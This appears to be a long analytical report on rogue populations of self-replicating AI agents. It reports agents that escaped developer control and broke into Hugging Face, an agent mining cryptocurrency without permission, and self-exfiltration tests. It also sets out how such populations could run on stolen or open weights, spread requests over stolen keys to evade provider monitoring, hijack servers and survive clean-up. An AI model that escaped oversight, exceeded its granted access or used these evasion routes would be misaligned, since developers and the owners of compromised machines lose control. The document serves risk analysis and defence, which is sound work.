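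Others suspected marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. However, Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI mentioned it.

The critics have a stronger argument about motive. Every agent in the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations was trying to complete an exercise or get a passing score for it, and copying its weights to a server abroad would not have helped. These incidents therefore raise the estimate of what frontier agents can do after getting loose much more than the estimate of how often they would try to live independently.

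### A frontier agent that leaves an open model behind

An agent could leave a model running on another machine without copying its own weights. It could download an open-weight model instead, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in Palisade's tests. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop this, because the agent would send only commands and the new machine would download the model.

The July agents had several of the things needed to start a population. They could run code on other people's servers, they shared tools, and they had broken into Hugging Face, one of the main sites that distribute open models. They don't seem to have installed an open model. The processes they controlled at Hugging Face handled datasets, and the machines running them may have had no graphics processors.

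A population could also begin without any agent wanting to survive. Suppose an agent with a difficult task and limited computing power sets up a helper on a hijacked server and tells it to keep working and to make more helpers if it needs them. The original agent's run then ends and the developer switches it off, but the helpers keep running. Nobody has reported such a case, but it would require only the kind of persistence that OpenAI trained for and a poorly worded instruction.

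The population loses skill in the exchange. Once the frontier agent is gone, its helpers can do only what the downloaded model can do. Given the lags estimated earlier, their time horizon would be less than half the frontier agent's, and perhaps as little as a tenth on consumer hardware. They would also be worse at replacing themselves. Palisade's Qwen models copied themselves in at most a third of attempts, while Opus 4.6 installed a copy of Qwen in 81 per cent.

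The frontier agent could partly make up for the loss by leaving good tools, working login details and a list of vulnerable machines. Guan and colleagues' worm shows how much good software can help a mediocre model, and the agents of 19 July showed that material left by earlier agents can be enough to regain access. But these resources become less useful as owners change passwords and fix flaws, and a weaker model would struggle to replace them, so such a population would probably be most dangerous in its first weeks.

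### Agents made of text

A third kind of agent uses a model hosted elsewhere, without having its own copy. Programs such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for running a personal agent, keep the agent's character, instructions and memories in a few text files. The rest of the software is free to download. For each decision, the program sends text over the internet to the hosted model and carries out the instructions in the reply.

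To reproduce, such an agent has to copy its files to another computer, install the program and supply a key to somebody's account with a model provider. If the files totalled 100 kilobytes, copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about a hundredth of a second, compared with 80 minutes for a 30-billion-parameter model. Almost any cheap server could run the copy, because the model itself runs on the provider's computers. The copy would also be as capable as the best model on sale, without anyone having stolen that model's weights. Each copy can edit its own files, so versions whose edits help them spread would become more common.

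A population that runs on a hosted model is vulnerable because every decision passes through the provider. The provider can read the requests for signs of what the agents are doing, and it can stop every copy using an account by closing that account, without having to find the infected machines. Few companies sell the most capable models, so together they could shut down most of such a population. Their models might also refuse to take part, and customers can't train the refusals out of a hosted model.

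But the provider must first notice the activity, and legitimate automated businesses also rent servers, open accounts and copy files all day. Anthropic, for example, took weeks to learn about the contractors who had gained access to Mythos Preview. Agents could also spread their requests over many stolen keys and several providers, so that no company saw more than a fraction of the activity.

The agents could also switch to an open-weight model. Many companies host these models, and the developers can't revoke access to them. If every host refused to serve the agents, those with access to a large enough machine could run the model themselves. The population would then be as independent as one that began with downloaded weights, and its skill would be limited in the same way.

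Text agents that depend on a hosted model are not a rogue population by a strict definition, because an organisation can still shut them down. In practice, a provider that hasn't noticed them isn't controlling them. In the meantime they could do harm, and they could collect money and stolen logins that would help them move to a model of their own.

### What remains of the choice between released and stolen weights

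Self-exfiltration is the only route without a human thief that, like weight theft, leaves a frontier model running outside its developer's control. It could matter even if it is much rarer than theft, because a government that steals a model will probably keep it under control. Suppose the chance of a theft within three years is 50 per cent, but only one theft in fifty leads to ungoverned agents. Theft then contributes a 1 per cent chance of a rogue population starting. A 2 per cent chance of self-exfiltration would contribute up to twice as much, since a model that escapes by itself is ungoverned from the start. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why counting thefts alone would understate the risk from frontier weights.

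In the other two cases, a frontier agent may start the population or a hosted model may run it for a while, but the copies that outlast a shutdown would be running open weights, which anyone can download. The two routes are therefore a reasonable way to classify what a lasting population runs on, but not how it begins. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still start a population that runs on open weights if one of its agents briefly escaped.

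## Who would start such a population, and could they afford to run it?

Almost anyone could start a population on a small open-weight model, which costs a dollar or two an hour to run. Far fewer people would want to, because the criminals and spies known to use AI agents want to keep control of them. One careful owner would probably hold stolen frontier weights at first, and running a single copy might take 20 or more expensive processors. The strongest open-weight models are also very large, so hardware limits who could run them too.

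### What criminals and spies do with agents

Anyone can download a published model, including pranksters, criminals, ideologues and careless experimenters. Most evidence about what these people want comes from companies that caught them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian spies used agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and to rebuild it if they had. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates ran 13 agents that gathered documents on a schedule, even while the operators were away. A lone hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month, using only stolen keys to AI services.

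These groups used Claude as a hosted service, so Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. Attackers who run open-weight models themselves are harder to observe. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, gives a rare view of one. One operator in Taiwan used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and broke into universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to carry out attacks. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law.

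The operator then switched to local models that had been modified not to refuse requests. These were less effective, made many mistakes and lacked sufficient hardware. The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

In July, hackers with suspected links to China attacked Taiwan's government with up to eight AI agents at a time. Tom's Hardware (2026), a technology news site, reports that they compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They built the system from free software for running agents, but investigators couldn't tell which model it used, so the case doesn't show whether states prefer open models.

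All these attackers wanted something from their agents, such as secrets or data to sell. An agent that nobody controls brings them none of that and may attract the police. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that criminals or states would start a rogue population deliberately, but better evidence that they might start one by accident, since they already leave agents unsupervised for long periods. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes what one financially motivated attacker's agents did in that time.

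### People who want an agent without an owner

A few developers, mostly in cryptocurrency, have set out to build agents that need no owner. Cryptocurrency suits this because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money, and an agent can hold a key without a legal identity.

Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network developed Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its agents issue their own digital tokens to pay their running costs. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two offspring once its tokens had a total nominal value of 500,000, presumably in dollars. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites a study of the project which found that some agents survived under market pressure while others went extinct, and that descendants grew more different from one another. But people bought the tokens, and holders voted on the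 offspring's traits.

Another project, tee_hee_he, tried to stop its developers from interfering. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) explains that the agent's wallet and social-media passwords were kept in a sealed part of a processor that nobody could open until a timer released them, so no developer could act as the agent during the run.

The most explicit attempt is Automaton, software that a developer called Sigil was offering in February 2026. Sigil described it as a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required" and said that an agent that cannot pay "stops existing". Sigil was also buying servers for a cloud service called Conway Cloud. Any automaton that rented a server there would still depend on a person who could switch it off.

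*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this objection in general terms. A wallet lets an agent pay for things automatically, but whoever runs its model or its servers can still shut it down. Hu and Fangting take nearly the opposite view, that only running out of money can stop an agent on a blockchain, and that anyone can revive it decades later by sending it more.

The disagreement is partly about which component has to survive. A blockchain can preserve a wallet and a program indefinitely, but a large language model needs physical processors, and their owners can shut them down. The survey's objection is therefore strong against an agent with one host, but weaker against one that runs an open-weight model and has enough money to move to another.

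None of these projects is known to have produced a rogue population, but they show that some people will try to launch an ownerless agent without any wish to cause harm. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect people to create such agents particularly for profit or as open-ended experiments. They think early versions will probably share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a share of their income. With a shared wallet, the developer could halt growth by withdrawing the money.

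An agent can also lose its owner without anyone planning it. Hu and Fangting imagine agents that keep trading after their owner dies, loses the keys or stops paying attention. Their paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it isn't evidence that this has happened. But people already forget to cancel subscriptions, and an agent that earned its own running costs would be easier to forget because it wouldn't appear on a bank statement.

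### Why a thief would keep the weights private

Very little public writing discusses what happens after weights are stolen. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives a short list of motives, which he describes as hastily written. There is no confirmed theft to check the list against.

He doubts that a thief could profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs. He thinks the best reason to steal a model is that the public can't use it yet. If an internal model made AI research five times as fast, a government that stole it could use it to catch up with the country that built it. To do so, the government would have to keep the model working on government projects, under supervision.

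A state has other reasons for secrecy. Banerjee points out that the state would suffer diplomatically if the theft became known, and that the developer could recognise its own model. For example, the developer could train the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspected. Exposure would also lead every developer to tighten its security, so the state might not be able to steal another model.

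On this reasoning, the typical holder of stolen frontier weights is a government that has a data centre and a research programme and doesn't want anyone else to have the weights. That government is much less likely to start a rogue population than any one enthusiast with a downloaded model. The risk from theft therefore depends on how the government could lose control.

### How control could fail

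A thief might resell the weights. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for them, although he is unsure they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only months behind. Each buyer would also have reasons to keep the model private, but would bring its own staff, contractors and security mistakes. If every holder had a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control, a single holder would have about a 6 per cent chance of losing control over three years. With five holders, the chance that at least one would lose control rises to 26 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but the risk grows with the number of holders whatever the starting figure.

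Criminals already trade stolen access to AI. Anthropic describes brokers who supply stolen keys to unauthorised resellers. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The case shows demand for unreleased models among criminals, though this one sought access and may not have wanted the weights.

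Stolen weights could leak a second time if a state's own people copied the file or stored it carelessly. Investigators of the attack on Taiwan found their evidence in an online archive of 1,395 files, which held details of the attackers' own system. If the attackers did work for a state, their security was poor for a state operation. But the archive was only 160 megabytes, and a model of one or two terabytes would be harder to expose by accident.

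A government could use the stolen model as a hacking agent or researcher and then fail to contain it. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had reached the internet, even though it had built both the model and the monitoring. A thief would know less about how the model behaves, wouldn't have the developer's monitoring tools unless it had stolen them too, and might have trained out the model's refusals.

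A spy agency has a good reason not to send the weights into a target's network, because the target could copy them. It would more likely keep the model on its own servers and send commands into the network, as OpenAI's agents in effect did at Hugging Face. An escape would then probably leave a smaller open model on the outside machines, unless the agent also got into the servers that held its own weights.

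**Deliberate publication.** Banerjee thinks hacktivists might publish a stolen model because they believe it should be free, while states probably wouldn't. He considers a theft by hacktivists very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending. The lone hacktivist Anthropic described shows how much AI can already help one motivated person, but that person targeted political parties' websites, which are far easier to attack than a frontier developer's weights. An insider who shared the hacktivists' beliefs would find the weights easier to steal.

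Publishing the stolen model would make it as widely available as any open-weight model. Far more people could download it, but perhaps not many more could run it.

### How much memory one copy needs

A running model normally keeps its weights in the memory of one or more GPUs. The weights take up as many bytes as the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful open-weight model in Palisade's replication tests, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take 54 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU and leaves 26 GB for the text the agent is working on. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would take 13.5 GB and fit on a good gaming graphics card, though rounding the weights this coarsely usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

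Developers of closed frontier models don't disclose their models' sizes, so this estimate uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in. Closed frontier models may be considerably larger or smaller. Nvidia (2026) lists K3's weights as four-bit numbers, so they take up 1.4 TB (2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes). One copy therefore needs at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights.

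In practice K3 needs more, because its published files come to 1.56 TB, which raises the minimum to 20 GPUs. A user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page describes running K3 on 16 newer GPUs with 141 GB each. Once loaded, the weights took up about 103 GB per GPU, or 1.64 TB in total, slightly more than 20 of the smaller GPUs could hold. Servers of this kind usually have eight GPUs, so three servers, or 24 GPUs, is a more realistic minimum. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more processors, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Spheron.

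K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the model has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time, plus two that are always active. This saves much calculation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The table uses the rental prices that Air and colleagues give for their own two models. The K3 figure is based on an assumed price of $2.50 to $4 per GPU per hour, the same as for Qwen3.5-122B.

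| Model | Weights | 80 GB GPUs per copy | Rent per hour | Copies that $1 million would run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 1 | $1–2 | 57–114 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 | $5–8 | 14–22 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 24 | $60–96 | 1 |

A prankster could run the smallest of these models for a weekend for the price of a restaurant meal. Running K3 for a year would cost about $530,000 to $840,000, which is trivial for a state but more than most individuals could afford. If somebody published a stolen model of K3's size, most people who downloaded it couldn't start it.

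One copy of the weights can serve more than one agent, however. In the user's test, K3 answered 54 requests at once and produced 147 tokens a second in total. If 54 agents shared one copy, each would get fewer than three tokens a second and cost between one and two dollars an hour. A large model is therefore not prohibitively expensive per agent, but running even one agent requires the whole cluster. All 54 agents would also stop if somebody switched off that cluster, whereas 54 copies of a small model could run in different places.

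### Renting, buying and hijacking

For a population to survive on rented machines, its expected revenue over a given period must at least cover the cost of running the model, storage, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, a condition Qu and colleagues write as *E*[*R*] ≥ *C*. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One GPU for the 27-billion-parameter model costs $168 to $336 a week, so that income would barely pay for one copy at the lowest price. A K3 cluster costs at least $10,000 a week.

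Honest work looked unpromising in 2025, when one of the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of the realistic freelance projects in a benchmark that Qu and colleagues cite. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this result is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Crime could also pay much better. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. A payment of $1.5 million would rent 24 GPUs for about 21 months even at the higher price. A more capable agent may be able to afford the larger hardware it needs if it can extort money and find a cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities.

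**Buying** machines helps a person start a population more than it helps the population grow. A hobbyist can run a small model on a home computer, and a state can build a data centre. But an agent that bought hardware would need somebody to install it and pay for the electricity, and that person could also switch it off.

**Hijacking** removes the rent but makes the size of the model matter more. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. A thousand hijacked servers with one GPU each could hold a thousand copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, but they might not hold even one usable copy of K3, because its GPUs must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Anthropic's television boxes did share a model over an ordinary network, but they produced less than half a token a second.

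An agent could also earn money with hijacked processors. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes research by a team affiliated with Alibaba, in which an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training. An agent can't run its model on GPUs that it is using for mining, so mining would help most on machines too small for the model.

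Large models are also harder to run unnoticed. A small one could run on a gaming computer or on the only GPU server of a small company that rarely checks it. Clusters that can run K3 belong mainly to cloud companies, AI developers, governments and large research institutions. The owner of 24 linked GPUs loses up to $96 in rental income for every hour that somebody else uses them without paying, which is a strong reason to investigate. A large model may best avoid detection by renting the machines as an ordinary customer would.

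### Large open models and large stolen ones

Most of these limits also apply to the strongest open-weight models, and K3 isn't the only example. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters and Thinking Machines' Inkling at 975 billion. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 15 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for Qwen 3.8, and would require seven for Inkling. A population running the best downloadable model would therefore need data-centre hardware too.

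A thief might get around the limit by using the stolen model to train a smaller one. The smaller model would be easier to run and hide but less capable, and training it would take time and hardware. Air and colleagues mention this technique, called distillation, as one way a rogue agent could lower its own hardware needs.

An agent using an open model could also avoid the cost of a cluster by paying per token for K3 from one of the companies that host it. But a respectable company probably wouldn't host a model it knew was stolen, so a population running on stolen weights would have to find and pay for all its own hardware, or persuade somebody with a data centre to take the risk.

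## How long would each kind of population stay ahead of defenders?

Under mid-range assumptions, a population running a stolen frontier model would have a better model than its defenders for about three months, and a better one than anyone could download for about nine and a half months. A population running open weights would always be behind the best models defenders can use. Either population could survive for years against defenders with better models, because they would still have to repair millions of machines and find every copy.

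### A calculation with two lags

The three-month and nine-and-a-half-month figures come from a simple calculation made for this comparison, not from a published forecast. It uses two quantities, both in months:

- *L* is the open-model lag, measured from the best model defenders can use.
- *G* is a stolen model's lead over that same model on the day of the theft.

If developers improve their models steadily, defenders get a model as good as the stolen one after *G* months. Open-weight developers reach each level *L* months after defenders do, so they match the stolen model after *L* + *G* months. Epoch AI puts this lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. With *L* = 6.5 and *G* = 3, defenders catch up after 3 months and open-weight developers after 9.5.

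A stolen model stays the same while defenders' models improve, so its initial lead of *G* months shrinks to *G* − *t* after *t* months. An open-weight population can switch to each new release as it comes out, which keeps it about *L* months behind.

| Months since the theft | Stolen model compared with defenders' best | Open-weight population compared with defenders' best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months ahead | 6.5 months behind |
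| 3 | Level | 6.5 months behind |
| 6 | 3 months behind | 6.5 months behind |
| 9.5 | 6.5 months behind | 6.5 months behind |
| 12 | 9 months behind | 6.5 months behind |

After nine and a half months, agents running the stolen model would do better to replace it with a newer open model. If they did, they would never fall more than *L* months behind.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model three months ahead of the defenders' best model has a time horizon 1.8 times as long. If it is 6.5 months behind instead, the defenders' model has a time horizon 3.5 times as long.

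A stolen model's lead starts to shrink on the day of the theft, even if its agents get loose much later. If a government kept the stolen weights secure for a year and then lost control of them, the resulting population would start nine months behind defenders and two and a half months behind the best downloadable model. A state that steals weights has good reasons to guard them, which means many of the more likely accidents would happen after the lead was gone.

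### What happened with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough check on these numbers, although nobody is known to have stolen it. Suppose a thief took it the day its training ended, which Cloutier and colleagues assume was in mid-February 2026. Anthropic's first partners got access on 7 April, about seven weeks later. The public got a related model in June, almost four months after the imagined theft. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about six and a half months after it.

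*G* would therefore have been less than two months for the partners and nearly four for everyone else, so three months is a reasonable middle value. The stolen model's lead over open weights would have been three months shorter than calculated. But GLM-5.3 caught up mainly in building software exploits, and it still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

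Forecasters had expected open-weight models to take longer to match Mythos. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox thought open models would probably need one to two years.

### If progress speeds up

The calculation assumes steady progress, but developers improve their models in bursts. A model stolen just before a quiet period would keep its lead longer, while one stolen a week before a big release could lose its lead as soon as the new model came out.

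Faster progress also makes each month of lead a bigger advantage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from eight. A three-month lead meant 1.3 times the capability at the old rate and means 1.7 times at the new one. At those rates, a 6.5-month lag puts an open-weight population behind by a factor of 1.8 and 3.1, respectively. So if the lags in months stay the same, faster progress makes a stolen model more dangerous while its lead lasts and leaves an open-weight population further behind.

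### If the copies can improve themselves

A population that has the weights can fine-tune them, which means training the finished model a little more on new examples. If this lets a stolen copy improve at a fraction *r* of the frontier's rate, defenders catch up after *G* / (1 − *r*) months and open-weight models after (*L* + *G*) / (1 − *r*) months.

| Copy's rate of improvement compared with the frontier's | Defenders catch up after | Open-weight models catch up after |
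|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9.5 months |
| A quarter | 4 months | 12.7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 19 months |
| Nine-tenths | 30 months | 95 months |

If the copies improved as fast as frontier models, defenders would never catch up, but the copies seem unlikely to keep pace in general ability. Frontier developers improve their models with enormous data centres, while a rogue population would have to rent or hijack every processor, and any processor it used for training could not run agents at the same time.

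Getting better at a few narrow skills would take much less. A population could fine-tune itself on records of its own successful break-ins, or keep better notes. In Anthropic's setup experiment, notes alone made a small model much more successful. Gains like these probably level off once the agents have learned the common problems. An open-weight population could make the same gains, so they help both kinds of population survive but do less to preserve a stolen model's lead.

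### Which models defenders actually have

The lags also assume that defenders use the best model available to them. In practice, developers decide which defenders get access to which model and when.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not release the model to everyone because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Curry reported in *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* (2026) that by late May Anthropic had strengthened its own safeguards enough to consider a public release. For an ordinary company, then, *G* depends partly on how long a developer takes to make a model safe to sell.

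OpenAI did something similar in November. *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that OpenAI trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes within limits set by the researcher. At first, only a small number of approved customers could use it (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Even Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access.

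If developers shared their internal models with defenders as soon as training ended, *G* would fall to about zero. Open-weight developers would still need 9.5 months to match those models, so defenders' lead over an open-weight population would grow from 6.5 months to 9.5. Developers could share access without sharing weights, but this would create more accounts that an intruder could use, as happened when contractors reached Mythos Preview.

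### When the best models refuse to help

Even a defender with a paid account may not be able to use the best model during an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using frontier models through commercial services. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

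Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the team reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen login details in the log outside the company. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

In the calculation's terms, Hugging Face had dropped to the level of an open-weight population. A stolen frontier model would be *L* + *G*, or 9.5 months, ahead of a defender in that position, instead of three months. But the weaker model was good enough for the job, even though one of the attacking models was more capable than any model on sale. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a company, and a defender who can see the whole log doesn't need to match the attacker's skill. This is only one case, though, and the July agents were trying to pass a test rather than survive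 a clean-up.

Anthropic partly addresses this with a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face advises having a capable model installed and checked before an attack begins. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the episode supports the case for open models, since a system that stops one attack could help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

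### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AISI describes the open-model lag as preparation time for defenders. It measured the lag in cyber skills at six to ten months for most of 2025, shrinking to four to seven months in mid-2026. So far, defenders have found far more flaws in that time than they have fixed.

In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects and reported 530 such flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them by 22 May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) noted how few flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details.

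The November figures look worse at first. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted 37,966 open-source findings. Anthropic's public register marked 217 of them as fixed, only 15 more than in September. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked that count against Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 flaws that had a fix, whether or not the maintainer had replied to the report.

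Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers by then, so a fairer rate is 629 out of 5,087, or about 12 per cent. Maintainers will probably eventually fix a larger share, because more than 60 per cent of the entries in the public register were less than two months old. These figures also exclude the partners' repairs to their own products.

Checking the findings is slow too. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all the findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described only minor ones. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of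 raw AI findings were reduced to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Much of this work falls to unpaid volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation team that catalogues flaws in JavaScript software stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October to rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the team watched for emergencies and none came. September was still the team's busiest month on record.

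Organisations with paid engineers and control of their own code can fix flaws much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. In November GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla had begun sending out updates. Early access to these models therefore helps most where someone has the job of fixing the flaws they find.

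### A fix can help the attacker first

A fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. Until then, the fix can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, timed how quickly Mythos Preview could turn security patches into working exploits. Given 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the model built its first working exploit in under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The median patch had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released a version of Firefox containing it. The model also built eight complete exploits for flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of their machines,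 and it forces a restart on day 11.

The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, which is easier to attack than a whole browser. Epoch AI's successful attacks with GLM-5.3 targeted the whole browser, and the model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the team spent a total of more than $100,000 on Firefox, mostly on preparation, and about as much on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Both browsers now update weekly.

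Most organisations patch flaws more slowly than browser makers do. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Poireault's magazine. jyn, a software developer, argues that installing fixes is now harder than writing them, since many critical systems need a site visit or a carefully staged update. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, BISI expects restricted access to give well-resourced defenders a temporary advantage, because securing critical infrastructure may take years.

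The calculation can include this delay as *P*, the number of months between defenders getting a model that can find a flaw and the fix reaching a given machine. A stolen model stays ahead of that machine's defences for *G* + *P* months. An open-weight population is ahead of them whenever *P* is greater than *L*.

| Kind of machine | Assumed *P* | Stolen model stays ahead for | Open-weight population is |
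|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 5.9 months behind |
| Ordinary company system | 3 months | 6 months | 3.5 months behind |
| Equipment with a yearly update | 12 months | 15 months | 5.5 months ahead |
| Abandoned device | Never patched | Indefinitely | Ahead indefinitely |

The browser figure is Mozilla's 19-day median, and the company figure is from Moody's. The yearly update is an illustration, but Xiao and colleagues warn that medical devices, industrial controls and household gadgets often wait a long time for fixes. The table is too pessimistic about machines with other protection. A firewall or second login check can stop an attack on an unpatched flaw, and network monitoring may reveal an intruder afterwards.

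An attacker with a brand-new model has little advantage over one with a six-month-old model when the target is an abandoned television box. Open models' lag behind the frontier therefore protects well-maintained machines much better than neglected ones.

### Removing every copy

Patching stops new infections but does not remove copies already running. Suppose defenders delete 99.9 per cent of a population of 10,000 agents. Ten copies remain, and if their number doubles every three days, the population is back to 10,000 in about a month. To eliminate it, defenders must keep removing copies faster than the survivors make new ones.

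Malicious software without any AI has often survived this kind of effort.

| Name | Approximate size | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Several million computers | An industry group took over its command addresses in 2009 | Nearly a million computers were still infected six years later |
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 devices at its peak | American prosecutors won guilty pleas from its three creators in 2017 | Other people built new botnets from its published code |
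| Emotet (2014) | 1.6 million computers in 2020–21 | Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 | It returned that November |

Conficker is the closest comparison to a population without an owner. Its creators had abandoned it by the time researchers at Delft University of Technology measured the clean-up. They found that computer owners were clearing infected machines even more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP. But the remaining copies did little harm, because defenders controlled the addresses from which the copies received commands. A population of AI agents would not have this weakness if its members could run their own models and make their own plans. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to spread its models over many machines to avoid this weakness.

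Mirai resembles the open route because one of its creators had already published the code, so it stayed available after their arrest. Even if defenders deleted every running copy of an open-weight population, someone could download the same model and start again the next day. A population built on stolen weights would be easier to eliminate for good, provided that nobody had posted the file and defenders also recovered the thief's copy.

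Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. In a rogue population, a few surviving agents might do that work themselves.

Worms have also spread long after a fix was available. WannaCry began spreading in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. NotPetya used the same flaw that June, after WannaCry had made it widely known, and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

These comparisons probably overstate how well AI agents would survive. Conficker was a small file that needed almost no computing power, so an owner could fail to notice it for years. A language model slows its machine down and raises the electricity bill. Copies with identical weights may also share a weakness. A researcher stopped the original WannaCry by registering a web address that every copy checked before spreading, and defenders might similarly find a message or trick that halts every copy of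 a model. One trick would be less likely to work on all the copies if they had fine-tuned themselves differently.

### Why defenders might still win

Defenders have far more computing power than a new rogue population would. OpenAI's *Daybreak* programme offers defenders $1 billion in credits for its models. Running 100 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 for a year would cost a rogue population between $53 million and $84 million. The comparison is loose because OpenAI sets the prices of what the credits buy, but only a very successful criminal operation could keep up with even this one programme.

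Defenders also have legal access to the machines. A company can openly scan its whole network, read its own source code and disconnect a suspicious computer. A cloud provider can check every server it owns, and a software maker can send an update to millions of users. A rogue agent must scan quietly and may lose its machine whenever somebody notices it. The defenders' advantage is weakest for household devices whose makers have gone out of business or stopped supporting them.

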